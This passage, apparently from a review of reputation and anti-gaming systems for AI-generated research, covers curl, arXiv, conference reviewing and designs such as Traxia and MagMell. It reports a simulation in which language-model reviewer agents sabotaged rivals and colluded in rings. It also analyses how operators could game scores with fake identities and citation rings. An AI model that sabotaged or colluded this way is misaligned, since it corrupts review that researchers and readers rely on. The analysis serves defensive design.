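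The payments ranged from $500 to $10,000, so anyone could send a made-up report at almost no cost for a small chance of a large reward. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026. Stenberg wrote that the reputation system on HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, had not been enough to keep the bad ones out. He decided not to charge people to submit reports, partly because a fee would also deter some people who had found real flaws.

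Reports fell sharply in February, but the project had also left HackerOne, so it is unclear which change was responsible. In March it returned to HackerOne, still without payments, and reports arrived at about twice the rate of 2025. "The slop situation is not a problem anymore", Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), and according to daily.dev's summary of the piece, the share of confirmed reports had returned to 15 or 16 per cent. When asked what the project had done differently, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Ending the payments therefore explains little of the improvement.

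The team's workload grew even though the reports got better. Where it used to get 100 reports with five real vulnerabilities among them, it would now get 200 with 30. That means six times as many vulnerabilities to fix, and 170 other reports to read and close instead of 95. By May, Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on the reports.

In October, 22 curl vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, including the first since 2023 that the team rated high severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). The team had refused all vulnerability reports in July so that its members could recover, which Stenberg called possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The break was good for the maintainers, but it also meant that the project couldn't learn about serious flaws from reports that month.

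### New hurdles at arXiv

arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, responded by relying more on other people's judgement. Since October 2025, its computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only if they have already passed peer review at a journal or conference, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes arXiv's reason, which is that language models have made such papers quick and easy to write.

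arXiv next restricted who may post. Until January 2026, a newcomer needed only an email address from a university or similar institution. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that first-time authors now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, because fraudulent submissions were increasing. In mathematics, arXiv automatically endorses people who have both an institutional address and a paper on arXiv that a co-author submitted (*Math Endorsement*). Anyone at a university could easily get an address, but a co-author or endorser has to know something about the person. Douceur's argument about vouching still applies, though, if dishonest endorsers lose nothing.

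In May 2026 arXiv added a one-year posting ban for authors whose papers contain clear evidence that they did not check a language model's output. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue has to accept their papers before arXiv will. TechYes (2026) lists examples of such evidence, including references to papers that don't exist and remarks from the model left in the text. A moderator has to document the problem and a section chair has to confirm it. Authors can appeal.

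A study by Zhenyue Zhao and others found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted online, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. Abalkina, a researcher interviewed for the article, welcomed the ban because it is aimed mainly at paper mills and not at legitimate authors. But she said there were already plenty of rules and not so many ways of enforcing them.

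The endorsement rule strengthens the ban, because an author who loses one account now needs an endorser to open another. In the earlier formula, this raises the maximum an author can lose. But the chance of getting caught is high only for authors who leave obvious traces. Someone who invents data but checks the references will escape detection, and the technology news site TNW points out that such problems still require peer review and institutional oversight.

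### Earning access by reviewing

Some conferences now make access depend on what an author has contributed. ICLR 2027 allows each author up to 20 submissions and requires anyone who submits three or more papers to review at least six. Only people with accepted papers at major venues qualify as reviewers. In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated how such rules might work when reviewers compete with the authors they judge.

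In the basic simulation, 500 agents in five research areas write and review papers over 20 cycles. Four reviewers score each paper, with some random error, and the top 27 per cent in each area are accepted. The team adjusted the version with honest reviewers to resemble NeurIPS and ICLR. It then let reviewers sabotage a rival by scoring a paper two levels too low, or collude by giving an ally's paper the top score. An audit catches 1 per cent of dishonest reviews and bars those reviewers from submitting papers for two cycles. The team ran 6,660 simulated conferences, the largest with 10,000 agents.

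A reputation system did worst when good scores on past papers let an agent submit more. When every agent had the same submission limit, reviewers sabotaged rivals at 10 per cent of their opportunities, and the total value of the accepted papers was 1.5 per cent lower than with honest reviewing. These figures rose to 61 per cent and 13.5 per cent when the limit depended on past scores. Reviewers then had more to gain by falsifying a rival's score, because a low score also held the rival back in later cycles. The audits were a weak deterrent, since a reviewer with a 1 per cent chance of missing two cycles loses on average only a fiftieth of one cycle's submissions.

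The success of collusion depended mostly on how the simulated conference assigned reviewers. With a ring of 20 among 10,000 reviewers and four reviewers assigned to each paper at random, a member's paper had on average 4 × 19/9,999, or 0.0076, reviewers from the ring. Collusion then got only 0.24 per cent of the ring's papers accepted. But large conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they want to review. When the simulated conference granted 30 per cent of ring members' bids, collusion got 71 per cent of the ring's papers accepted.

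If an author has *m* allies and the conference grants each one's bid with probability π, the chance that at least one of them reviews the paper is at least

1 − (1 − π)^*m*,

whatever the size of the conference. With 19 allies, the conference would have to grant fewer than 0.55 per cent of their bids to keep that chance below 10 per cent. A repository that lets agents choose which claims to review would have the same weakness, and random assignment is the obvious remedy.

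Rules that reserve reviewing for people with accepted papers also put newcomers at a disadvantage. In a version where the population grew from 500 to 2,000 and an accepted paper qualified an agent to review for 24 cycles, established agents' acceptance rate was half a percentage point higher than newcomers' when everyone was honest, and 3.2 points higher with sabotage and collusion.

Li and colleagues also had language models play the agents in 90 smaller conferences, each with two rings of five. Ring members run by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sabotaged outsiders in 75 per cent of the cases where they could, compared with 12 per cent for other reviewers. For Qwen3.7-Flash, the rates were 30 and 13 per cent. When ring members were told to care only about their own papers, their rates fell to 39 per cent for DeepSeek and 26 per cent for Qwen, still well above those of other reviewers. Telling agents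 that they belong to a group may therefore lead them to collude even if their operators didn't ask them to.

These are simulations, and their prompts offered sabotage as an option and stated its payoffs, so they don't show how often real reviewers would choose it. When DeepSeek played the agents, allowing sabotage alone had the opposite effect, raising the value of the accepted papers by 8 per cent with equal limits and 15 per cent with limits that rose with scores. This may be because the agents held back fewer papers in those games.

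### When checking gets cheaper too

Agents can easily check results as well as produce them. A program can look up every reference in a paper, and an agent can rerun its code overnight. If a repository does this for every submission, *q* comes close to 1 for the errors that these checks detect, and a small penalty is enough to deter them. The five additives that succeeded by chance would still pass these checks.

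Automated checking works best where a program can test whether a result is right, as with Lean proofs and much software. AI is also getting better at checking arguments written in ordinary language. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia pairs a proof generator with a checker that sends flawed proofs back for revision. It solved six of ten unpublished research problems in a challenge that mathematicians ran in February 2026. But Thang Luong, who led that work, expects "proof indigestion", with breakthroughs arriving faster than people can review them. Automated checking works much less well in laboratory science, because automated laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields.

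Agents can speed up only part of most checks. Suppose an expert needs ten hours to rerun and inspect an analysis and two more to judge whether the conclusion follows. If agents take over the first part, the expert can check six times as many papers. But if the number of papers has grown a hundredfold, the share that gets a full check still falls by a factor of about 17.

Reproducing a bug shows that it exists, but someone who knows how people use the software still has to decide whether an attacker could do harm with it. Curl ran into this limit in November 2026, after joining a programme in which Anthropic scans important free software for security flaws. The first scan reported 45 vulnerabilities, each with a way to reproduce the problem and many with a suggested fix, according to Stenberg in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Of these, 41 were real problems, but the maintainers classed only five as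 vulnerabilities and the other 36 as ordinary bugs. The team needed days to assess all 45. Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if later findings were as trivial.

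## What reputation systems have been designed for AI-generated science?

Curl and arXiv have had to adapt systems built for human contributors. A few designers have designed systems for AI agents from the start. The most detailed design is Traxia, a platform where agents would publish papers, review one another's work and build reputations. *Traxia* (Dogah, 2026) sets out the platform's rules and formulas but reports no results from using them, and only part of the platform exists as a prototype.

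An agent on Traxia signs its papers with a cryptographic key. Its account also lists the ORCID identifier (a free ID number for researchers) of a human researcher who remains responsible for the agent's work. A permanent history records the agent's language model and every later change to it. Each entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry, so if anyone alters an old entry, the code in the next one no longer matches.

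If an agent uses an open model, it runs in Verified Mode, and the platform checks the declared model against public repositories. Tern's company rents a closed model, so Tern would run in Attested Mode. A human attester would sign Tern's history and stake some of their reputation on its accuracy, and every paper and review by Tern would carry an "Attested" badge. Dogah concedes that a dishonest operator could still register an invented history with the help of a dishonest attester. Even an honest attester may not know when the developer changes the model.

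### Scoring a paper before anyone has tested it

Traxia gives each paper a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.4 × confidence + 0.35 × replication + 0.25 × trace.

Confidence is the author's own confidence in each claim, averaged over the paper. Replication is the share of replication attempts that succeeded, or 0.5 if there have been no attempts. Trace is the share of claims for which the author has supplied a complete chain of reasoning that a program can follow.

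Dogah's example is a study of social media use and depression among 412 students in Ghana. Its three claims have an average confidence of 0.796, and the study has a complete trace and no replications. Its score is 0.318 + 0.175 + 0.25, or 0.743.

Here is what other authors with a complete trace would get:

| Stated confidence | Replications | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 79.6% (Dogah's example) | None | 0.743 |
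| 100% | None | 0.825 |
| 50% | None | 0.625 |
| 50% | One success | 0.800 |
| 100% | One failure | 0.650 |

A paper whose author claims to be certain of everything scores 0.825 before anyone has tested it. That is higher than the score of a paper whose author was 50 per cent confident and whose result a laboratory then confirmed. Even if the certain author's result fails its only replication, the paper still ranks above an untested paper whose author was 50 per cent confident.

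In Traxia, every ten percentage points of extra confidence add 0.04 to a paper's score, whether or not the claim is right. Overconfidence would also earn an agent a larger share of a research bounty, which is a reward in reputation points. If two agents answer the same bounty, they split it in proportion to their papers' scores, so an agent that claims certainty would get 53 per cent and one with Dogah's example paper would get 47 per cent. A Brier score would penalise the overconfident author once the claim failed. Traxia could leave confidence out of the paper's score and use it later to measure the author's calibration.

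The example also shows how easily authors could misunderstand "confidence". Its third claim is that a program can identify depressed students with an AUC (a measure of how well it separates two groups) above 0.80. The confidence interval given for the claim, 0.80 to 0.91, is the estimated range of the AUC, not of confidence in the claim. By this method, a researcher almost certain that a program's AUC was 0.6 would seem only 60 per cent confident.

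Dogah chose the weights by judgement and plans to calibrate them. He argues that moderate changes to the weights wouldn't reverse the order of two papers unless their components were nearly identical, but two papers in the table are a counterexample. With weights of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.25, which are within the range he considers, the confirmed paper with 50 per cent confidence scores 0.85 and the untested paper with full confidence scores 0.775, which reverses their order.

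The replication term is also easy to move. One successful replication raises it from 0.5 to 1, whereas a beta score would rise only to 0.67. Traxia weights each replication by how closely it follows the original method, but the weight cancels out when there is only one replication, so a loose imitation counts as much as a close one. The definition calls for independent replications, but the formula doesn't discount replications by the same operator's other agents.

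Traxia would also compare each new paper with up to 500 earlier ones to find contradictions. Two claims count as contradictory if they can't both be true and their confidence intervals don't overlap. Suppose Tern is 85 to 95 per cent confident that its oxide beats the standard catalyst, and a laboratory is 85 to 95 per cent confident that it doesn't. The two papers wouldn't count as contradictory, because their intervals are identical. If the laboratory were only 5 to 15 per cent confident that the oxide is no better, it would agree with Tern, but the platform would flag the papers as contradictory because the intervals don't overlap.

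### Buying an h-index

Traxia ranks agents by an h-index, which determines, among other things, whether they may post bounties or bet on research questions. To give an agent an h-index of 20, its operator needs 20 papers by that agent and 20 more that each cite all of them. The citing papers can come from other accounts.

To discourage this, Traxia counts a citation as a tenth of a citation if it comes from the same agent or from another agent linked to the same ORCID identifier. The operator then needs 200 citing papers, which raises the total from 40 papers to 220. Dogah estimates that an agent can do a literature synthesis for $2 to $20 in model fees. At that price per paper, the h-index would cost $440 to $4,400 under Traxia's rule and $80 to $800 without it.

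The discount applies only if the accounts share an ORCID identifier. Registering for one takes little more than an email address, so an operator could get a second one and pay the lower price. Like the storage network in Douceur's example, Traxia relies on an outside body to give each person only one identity.

Traxia's main defence is that all of these papers would have to pass review. Specialist agents would rate each paper on five criteria, including whether its stated confidence is accurate, so they might catch an author who claims to be certain of everything. Other agents would look only for flaws and earn reputation when their challenge led the author to revise a claim. A human arbiter would then read both sets of reviews and decide whether to publish the paper.

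An arbiter who sees 20 thin papers that all cite the same 20 papers may well become suspicious. But human review limits how many papers Traxia can publish. If agents submitted 1,000 papers a month and each took an arbiter two hours, the platform would need about a dozen full-time arbiters. Dogah says the design is not meant for publication at superhuman scale. The h-index also helps determine who may act as an arbiter, so the platform would have to choose its first arbiters some other way. A manufactured h-index might also help someone become an arbiter.

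The prototype includes the paper score and part of the identity system, but the review process is still in development. The defences against inflated scores are therefore less advanced than the scores.

### Stakes

Traxia's other defence, staking, is only a proposal. An agent could stake some of its reputation on its own paper or someone else's. It would lose points if the paper was retracted and gain points if the paper's replication score passed a threshold.

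The agent would not lose points for a failed replication alone, and journals rarely retract papers for failing to replicate. Suppose an agent stakes ten points on each of 100 papers without reading them. Fifty replicate and fifty fail, and the platform retracts two of the failures. If bonuses and penalties are equal, the agent gains points on 50 papers and loses points on two.

The platform could fix this by taking the stake whenever a replication fails. If a success earns *b* points, a failure costs *s*, and the paper has a probability *p* of holding up, staking on it pays only if

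*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *s*.

If an agent loses as much from a failure as it gains from a success, it should stake on any paper with a better than even chance of success. If it loses nine times as much as it gains, it should stake only when it is more than 90 per cent sure.

Stakes can also be in money, which prevents an operator from escaping a penalty by changing names. But they don't make up for a lack of testing. If a repository checks only one claim in a hundred, deterring a false result worth $100 takes a stake of $9,900, which honest operators have to lock up too. If the test takes four months and the money could earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere, they would lose $165 in earnings on each claim, more than the false result was worth. If the repository checked half of its claims, a stake just over $100 would be enough, and locking it up would cost less than $2.

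*Tempting the Agent* (2026), a theoretical study of markets where AI agents can change identity, finds another drawback of stakes. For agents that stay honest, a higher stake never increases the most profitable level of effort and can reduce it. A stake that stops some agents from cheating may therefore lead others to work less carefully. Paying agents a return on their stakes can reduce the harm from tying up money they could use elsewhere.

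A platform also has to decide when to return a stake. MagMell, Prost's design for scientific publishing, would hold it long enough for slow signals such as citations to arrive.

### The lead agent's checks

ClawdLab, which Weidener and colleagues built partly in response to Moltbook, uses tools instead of popularity to assess results. Its agents work in laboratories, each with a lead agent (the "principal investigator") and specialists that search the literature, analyse data, criticise or summarise. When a specialist finishes a task, the lead checks the result with an outside tool it chooses, such as Lean for a proof or a structure-prediction service for a protein. The lead then calls a vote, which is decided by majority. The vote counts only if at least half of the laboratory's active members, and never fewer than two, vote for or against.

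Weidener and colleagues argue that this design resists Sybil attacks, because extra agents can only do more research and can't call a vote. Suppose an honest lead has four specialists and an attacker adds ten more. The argument holds for false results, which the ten can't get past the lead. But they can delay or reject a correct one, because any member can file a critique that the laboratory must resolve before it votes, and the attacker has ten of the 15 votes.

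An attacker can also avoid an honest lead by starting their own laboratory. Anyone with an account can start one from a forum post that has attracted enough interest, and the attacker's other accounts can supply that interest. The attacker could then run the lead and two specialists, and accept anything.

Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest lead could accept work without the required evidence. They call this a problem of trust in leadership, and point out that anyone can inspect the public logs of tool results, critiques and votes. Someone would have to read those logs to notice a missing check. The design has no score for which leads have been right before, which a reader comparing several laboratories would want to know.

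An honest lead can also choose a tool that tests the wrong thing. If it reran Tern's simulation of the cerium oxide, the numbers would match and the claim would pass. Readers need to know which tool the lead used, because a result recorded only as "verified with a tool" could have been checked with a Lean proof or with a second run of a faulty model.

The team's example laboratory looked into errors in protein databases. A lead agent and a literature agent worked through a list of reviews, and a third agent then joined and wrote a summary within five minutes. If the first two were the only members when the laboratory accepted the reviews, the literature agent must have voted on its own work to meet the two-vote minimum. The team reports no comparison of the summary with known database errors. By February 2026 only the developers' own agents had used ClawdLab, and the team planned to add signed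 claims and a monitor for suspicious voting before admitting others.

### Paying agents in computing credits

The same team runs Beach.science, a more open forum where agents post ideas and analyses. An early count showed 52 agents and 924 hypotheses, or about 18 each. Under a planned reward system, contributions that pass tests of rigour, novelty and usefulness would earn computing credits, so that a productive agent could pay for its own work.

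That arrangement could also finance a lot of poor work. Suppose a contribution costs 50 cents to produce and earns $5 if it passes. An agent whose contributions pass only 20 per cent of the time would spend $50 on a hundred attempts and earn $100 in credits, enough to make 200 more. Charging $1 for each failure would turn its $50 profit into a $30 loss, and only agents that passed more than a quarter of the time would make money.

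The tests may be easy to influence, because they measure usefulness partly by how much other agents engage with a contribution and cite it. An operator's agents could cite one another and all earn credits. The team described the credits before introducing them, so nobody knows how strict the tests would be.

### Separate records for different kinds of work

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a framework for agents that write and check software, but its record-keeping would suit science too. It keeps a separate record, or "reputation card", for each kind of task. Each entry gives the outcome, the date, the method used to check the work and the strength of that method. Rules based on the relevant card determine which agent gets a job, what data it may see, how closely its work is checked and how much money it must deposit. The paper gives a specification and a worked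 example but no experiments.

In the example, a client needs a security audit of a financial program that controls $10 million. Agent A has done 500 debugging tasks with a 92 per cent success rate, according to automated tests. Agent B has done 50 debugging tasks with an 88 per cent success rate and 30 expert-checked security audits with an 85 per cent success rate. A single beta score for all their work would favour A, by 0.92 to 0.86. If only expert-checked audits count, B scores 0.83 and A gets 0.5, the score a newcomer starts with, so B gets the job.

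The choice is harder if weaker checks also count. In the example, suppose A also passed ten audits that only automated scanners checked. If a scanner's check counts as much as an expert's, A's audit score is 0.92 and A gets the job. If it counts for a quarter as much, A's score is 0.78 and B stays ahead. A and B tie when a scanner's check counts for about 38 per cent as much as an expert's.

The framework counts expert review as stronger evidence than an automated check but doesn't specify how much stronger, so nobody can calculate A's score. Chishti and colleagues list this as an open problem. Solving it would require measuring how often each kind of check approves faulty work.

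Separate cards also don't stop an agent from choosing easy jobs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how agents hand tasks to one another, warns that an agent can improve its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Suppose one agent succeeds in 95 per cent of easy audits and 50 per cent of hard ones, while another succeeds in 98 per cent of easy audits and 70 per cent of hard ones. The first agent's overall success rate is 93 per cent if only 5 per cent of its audits are hard. The second agent's rate is 84 per cent if half of its audits are hard, even though it is better at both kinds. Splitting the card by difficulty would fix this, but each new card would start with no evidence.

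Zhang and colleagues point out in *AgentValve* that a good score doesn't limit how much a client can lose if the agent fails. Chishti and colleagues would require a deposit, which the agent could lose for poor work. But an auditor earning, say, $50,000 is unlikely to deposit close to the $10 million a client might lose, so the client would still carry most of the risk.

### A record without a score

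*Symposium* (Pratt, 2026) describes a shared, permanent record for a small research community, such as a laboratory or a company, whose members would mostly be AI agents. Pratt deliberately leaves out scores because he argues that trust depends on what a reader wants to do with a result, as in Jøsang's example of the fraying rope. Nobody can change an entry after it is published, so members correct mistakes by adding new entries.

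The main kind of entry is an argument. Its author must state the claim, where it applies, the evidence, any assumptions, the purpose of the investigation and a verdict in words. Members can cite data as evidence only if the member who published it has marked it as suitable for that use. For each piece of evidence, the argument's author can also state what result would have counted against the claim.

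In Tern's case, an entry might give the simulation's output as evidence and list "the simulation represents the real oxide well" as an assumption. After the failed laboratory test, a reader could see which step to doubt and find other entries that depend on it. A lower score for Tern would not show this.

Pratt's example uses an invented study in which blocking the MYC gene stops the growth of four lung cancer cell lines. An agent records the measurements and the researchers' general conclusion as separate pieces of evidence, and notes that they come from the same study and so don't confirm each other. The agent concludes that the study gives good reason to expect the same effect in a fifth cell line, but doesn't show that it occurs.

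Software can check that an agent has filled in every required field, but not that what it wrote makes sense. If an author justified an assumption with "because I say so", other members would have to notice. Verdicts are in ordinary language, so working out how often an agent has been right would mean reading its arguments and finding out what happened to each claim, and a busy agent might publish dozens in a day. Communities can add their own scores.

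Pratt also hopes that communities will record failed experiments and abandoned ideas, which human researchers rarely have time to write up. These records would help readers judge how many attempts it took to get a striking result, although Symposium doesn't force an agent to record every attempt. Pratt has released working software and leaves testing it with researchers to future work.

### Tracking producers from outside

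The designs so far cover only agents that join them, and an unreliable producer has little reason to do so. In *Design Sketches* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a service called "reliability tracking" that could rate public figures and organisations without their cooperation. It would collect their past public statements and take a sample. A language model would then check factual claims against primary sources, predictions against later events, and promises against what they did. Readers would see a rating for each type of statement, broken down by topic, and a warning if the record was bad.

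Forethought thinks this is more or less feasible with current technology and says early prototypes exist. It estimates that assessing one person's record would cost between a few cents and several hundred dollars, depending on how many statements the service checked and how carefully. The expense could be worthwhile if many readers used the same assessment.

Forethought suggests science as one of the starting places for reputation systems. A service could track which features of a study, including who did it, make it more likely to replicate, or check whether abstracts accurately describe their papers' results. Checking abstracts requires no new experiments, so it could produce ratings for AI agents almost immediately, but a paper with an accurate abstract can still be wrong.

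New scientific results don't fit well into the service's categories. A model can check a politician's claim about unemployment against official statistics, but the primary source for Tern's claim about the oxide is Tern's own paper. The service would have to treat Tern's claim as a prediction and wait for a laboratory to test it.

People could improve their ratings by saying only obvious things or by deleting statements that turned out badly. Forethought proposes to track who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. It also expects people with poor ratings to attack the service or sue it, and recommends publishing the method in full. An AI operator could also publish under a new name, and the service would then have to link the accounts to one operator. Without a registration system, it would have less information to do that than Traxia would.

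### The designs compared

None of the papers on these designs reports results with outside users. ERC-8004, the public register of agents, did attract outside users, but by May 2026 nobody had put its part for checking agents' work into operation. Traxia and AgentReputation depend on similar checks, so they too could end up with many registered agents and very little evidence about outcomes.

| Design | Identity | Evidence | Rule | Consequence | Status |
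|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traxia | Signing key, version history and a named researcher | Stated confidence, replications, reasoning traces, citations | Weighted sum for papers, h-index for agents | Rank, bounties and other privileges | Scores and identities partly built, review in development, staking proposed |
| ClawdLab | Account with a role in a laboratory | Tool results and critiques | Lead agent's check, then a majority vote | Laboratory accepts or rejects the work | Running with the developers' own agents |
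| Beach.science | Agent's account | Rigour, novelty, use by other agents | Tests of quality | Computing credits | Forum is a prototype, credits not yet introduced |
| AgentReputation | Agent, with a deposit | Task outcomes and the strength of each check | Separate record for each kind of task | Jobs, access to data, size of deposit | Specification only |
| Symposium | Named member of a community | Declared evidence and assumptions | No score | Readers decide for their own purposes | Software released, invented example only |
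| Reliability tracking | Public name of a person or organisation | Past statements compared with sources and outcomes | Rating by topic and type of statement | Warnings to readers | Design sketch, with early prototypes |

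## Can signals be combined so that gaming them does not pay?

Most of the tricks described so far raise one measure but show up in another. Members of a citation ring get more citations, but an unusually large share of them come from people they cite back. An author who floods a repository with generated papers has more chances of being cited, but most of the papers attract no attention. Prost builds on this observation in the most developed analysis so far of gaming in scientific publishing. He examines how to choose and combine measures, or signals, so that faking them is not worthwhile.

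The idea comes from medicine. When doctors treated HIV with one drug at a time, the virus became resistant in nearly all patients within months. In the mid-1990s they began giving three drugs together. A mutation that defeats one class of drug doesn't defeat the others, so a virus with a single mutation still can't multiply. Some antibiotics work even better together, because bacteria that become resistant to one become more sensitive to another. In the same way, Prost wants any trick that inflates one signal to expose the cheat on another. The comparison has limits, since viral mutations are random, while an operator can read the rules and plan a combination of tricks, though only within a budget.

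### Average or minimum

Suppose a repository gives Tern one signal for citations and one for replications, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If Tern behaves honestly, its citation signal is 0.6 and its replication signal is 0.5. A citation ring would raise the citation signal by 0.3 and lower the replication signal by 0.1, perhaps because papers written for the ring rarely replicate. Faked replications would raise the replication signal by 0.2.

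| What the operator does | Citations | Replication | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Citation ring | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.4 |
| Ring and faked replications | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Faked replications only | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

The ring raises Tern's score by 0.1 if the repository averages the signals, and lowers it by 0.1 if the repository uses the lowest signal. But Tern's operator can also fake replications, which raises the minimum from 0.5 to 0.6, so gaming is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.1 in the same units as the score. The last row shows that the operator doesn't need the ring. Scoring by the minimum works only against people who can't fake the weakest signal.

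### When gaming pays

Prost's main theorem covers any number of signals and tricks. In his linear model, signal *j* has the value

*s*<sub>j</sub> = *h*<sub>j</sub> + *g*<sub>1</sub>*C*<sub>1j</sub> + *g*<sub>2</sub>*C*<sub>2j</sub> + …

Here *h*<sub>j</sub> is the signal's honest value, *g*<sub>i</sub> is how much the operator uses trick *i*, and *C*<sub>ij</sub> is the effect of one unit of that trick on the signal. Each unit of trick *i* costs *c*<sub>i</sub>, and the operator wants to maximise the lowest signal minus the total cost. There are two possibilities:

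- Some mix of tricks raises every signal by more than the mix costs. The operator can then repeat the mix, and the gain grows without limit.
- No such mix exists. The net gain from gaming is then at most max *h*<sub>j</sub> − min *h*<sub>j</sub>, the gap between the producer's best and worst honest signals.

Tern's gap is 0.1. Suppose the ring costs 0.05 and each batch of faked replications costs 0.15. One ring and two batches would cost 0.35 and raise both signals by only 0.3, which isn't worth it. The operator does best by buying half a batch, which raises replication to 0.6 for 0.075, a net gain of 0.025. If the price of a batch falls to 0.10, the ring and two batches cost only 0.25, and the operator profits each time it buys them. The gains would stop once the signals reached their maximum, but by then the score would no longer reflect Tern's work.

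At the original prices, the operator's gains are limited because no trick raises a weighted average of the signals (30 per cent citations, 70 per cent replication) by as much as it costs. The ring raises this average by 0.02 and costs 0.05, while a batch of faked replications raises it by 0.14 and costs 0.15. The lowest signal can never be higher than the average, so the operator can't end up with more than Tern's honest weighted average of 0.53 after costs.

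If a repository openly used those weights, gaming it would gain nothing. But its designer would have to know the effect and price of every trick to find them. With equal weights, each ring costs 0.05 and raises the average by 0.1, and the operator can keep buying rings. Using the minimum instead limits the damage even if nobody knows the right weights, as long as such weights exist. If they don't, as when a batch costs 0.10, the minimum fails too.

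Combining two signals protects against gaming only if faking them takes different resources. Agents' votes, reviews and citations are all text that a language model can generate, so an operator who can fake one can fake all three, and using the lowest of the three as the score adds little protection. Producing a laboratory measurement or a Lean proof takes different resources from generating votes, reviews or citations.

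A repository that gives out rewards before any replications have arrived is in effect relying on citations alone.

Using the minimum also makes gaming harder to learn by trial and error. If all of an agent's signals are equal, its score does not rise until the agent finds a way to raise every signal. An average rises when any one signal does, so the agent can learn to game them one at a time.

### MagMell and its simulated attackers

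MagMell applies these ideas to a network where researchers publish papers and assess one another's work. Prost has specified it but not built it. Libraries, universities and learned societies would maintain a permanent log of publications, citations, reading and assessments, and anyone could run a scoring program on the log.

The standard program uses ten signals and sets an author's score to the lowest one. One signal measures merit by the recognition that the author's papers get each year from trusted members. Recognition from outside a paper's own field usually counts for more. The other signals are alarms, which lower the score only when their values are abnormal. An alarm goes off if an author's supporters are poorly trusted, if the author cites too many of them back, or if too few of the author's papers attract any recognition.

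Because of Cheng and Friedman's theorem, MagMell measures trust from fixed starting points. It would use five separate groups of members, chosen partly by lot, and take the median of their results. Someone who captured two of the groups still couldn't control the outcome.

Some of the rules assume that members are human. MagMell would refuse a review of a 7,000-word paper if the reviewer had opened it less than 15 minutes earlier, and would let each member read about 28 such papers a week. An AI agent could read the paper in seconds and wait until the 15 minutes had passed. These rules would limit how much each account reviews, but they wouldn't show whether the agent had read carefully.

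Prost tested the scoring on invented populations of 3,000 researchers. He simulated floods of generated papers, networks of fake identities, and collusion rings. Here is how each attack changed the percentile rank of a newcomer with one strong paper. (The geometric mean multiplies the signals together and takes a root, so one low signal hurts more than in an ordinary average.)

| Attack | Minimum | Average | Geometric mean | Merit signal only |
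|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 generated papers | +3.1 | −10.4 | −21.9 | +3.0 |
| 20 generated papers | −51.4 | −8.0 | −33.7 | +9.4 |
| 20 citations from fake identities | −60.0 | +14.6 | −25.9 | +15.9 |
| 400 citations from fake identities | −61.8 | +42.0 | −16.0 | +39.0 |
| 20 citations from a ring | −48.3 | −15.3 | −38.4 | +23.6 |
| 400 citations from a ring | −61.8 | −10.7 | −42.9 | +39.4 |

Taking the minimum of the signals lowered the attacker's score in every attack except the smallest flood. The pattern was the same for an established researcher and for one in a narrow field, who both lost at least 15 points when an attack used 20 or more papers or citations. These figures leave out the resources an attack requires, so the small gains might not be worthwhile.

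All the data are synthetic, and the result for floods depends on Prost's guess that ten generated papers would attract one citation between them. If agents' papers were cited as often as people's, the alarm for neglected papers would not go off. He also tried only a few fixed attacks. In a planned simulation, attackers would search for the best combination. He doesn't claim that MagMell's signals meet the theorem's condition for limiting the gains.

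Using the minimum protects against gaming but ranks honest researchers less accurately than the average does, because it ignores most of the information in the other signals. The correlation between honest researchers' rank and the true quality of their work was 0.51 with the minimum and 0.62 with the average. When citations were a weaker guide to quality, the correlations were 0.31 and 0.49. The geometric mean is a strong alternative, since it ranked honest researchers more accurately than the minimum (0.57) and every attack still lowered the attacker's rank.

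About 5 per cent of honest people also lost at least ten points to an alarm, which would send their accounts to a human examiner. The share was 9.5 per cent among those with an unusual but legitimate habit, such as fast reading, and 3.5 per cent among the rest. 23 per cent of honest researchers would have ranked higher under a new name, so MagMell still needs to make new identities hard to obtain.

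An alarm can also miss a large group of cheats. Some of MagMell's alarms react only to the most abnormal 2 per cent of accounts. In a separate simulation, a coalition made up 5 per cent of the authors, so most of its members did not stand out. They ranked 34 points above honest authors of the same quality, not much less than the 45 points they gained with no alarms. Adding a fixed limit on citing one's supporters back put them 27 points below the honest authors. A repository full of AI agents would need fixed limits even more, because one operator's copies could easily make up the majority of accounts.

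### Criticism that nobody settles

MagMell would also reward good reviewing. Reviewers would stake reputation on their praise or criticism, and the program would later compare the paper's reception with a forecast based on its authors' records. Praising a paper that everyone expects to do well would therefore earn nothing. If a paper did 0.4 better than forecast, on a scale from −1 to 1, a reviewer who staked ten points on praise would gain 1.2 points. One who staked ten on criticism would lose 1.8, because Prost sets a higher penalty for unfounded criticism.

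Only readers from outside the reviewer's field count, to stop friends from confirming one another's praise. If fewer than ten of them have read the paper by the deadline, the reviewer gets back only the stake. In a simulation with 1,500 established authors and a deadline of 26 weeks, 98 per cent of honest criticisms remained unsettled, compared with 51 per cent of honest praise. A few of these cases were unsettled because the outcome was too close to the forecast, and the rest because the paper had too few outside readers. On average, a criticised paper had 1.4 outside readers and a praised one had 79.

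Criticisms go unsettled because the papers that deserve them already rank low, so hardly anyone outside the field opens them. Even when Prost stopped criticism from lowering a paper's visibility, 97 per cent of criticisms went unsettled.

Making everyone spend 15 per cent of their reading on criticised papers reduced the unsettled share to 81 per cent. It also took attention away from other work, and the correlation between rank and quality fell from 0.85 to 0.73. Counting more readers as independent reduced the share to 84 per cent, but reviewers who praised papers at random then gained overall. Prost also suggests settling criticism with replications or with panels of qualified members drawn at random, but he hasn't tested either.

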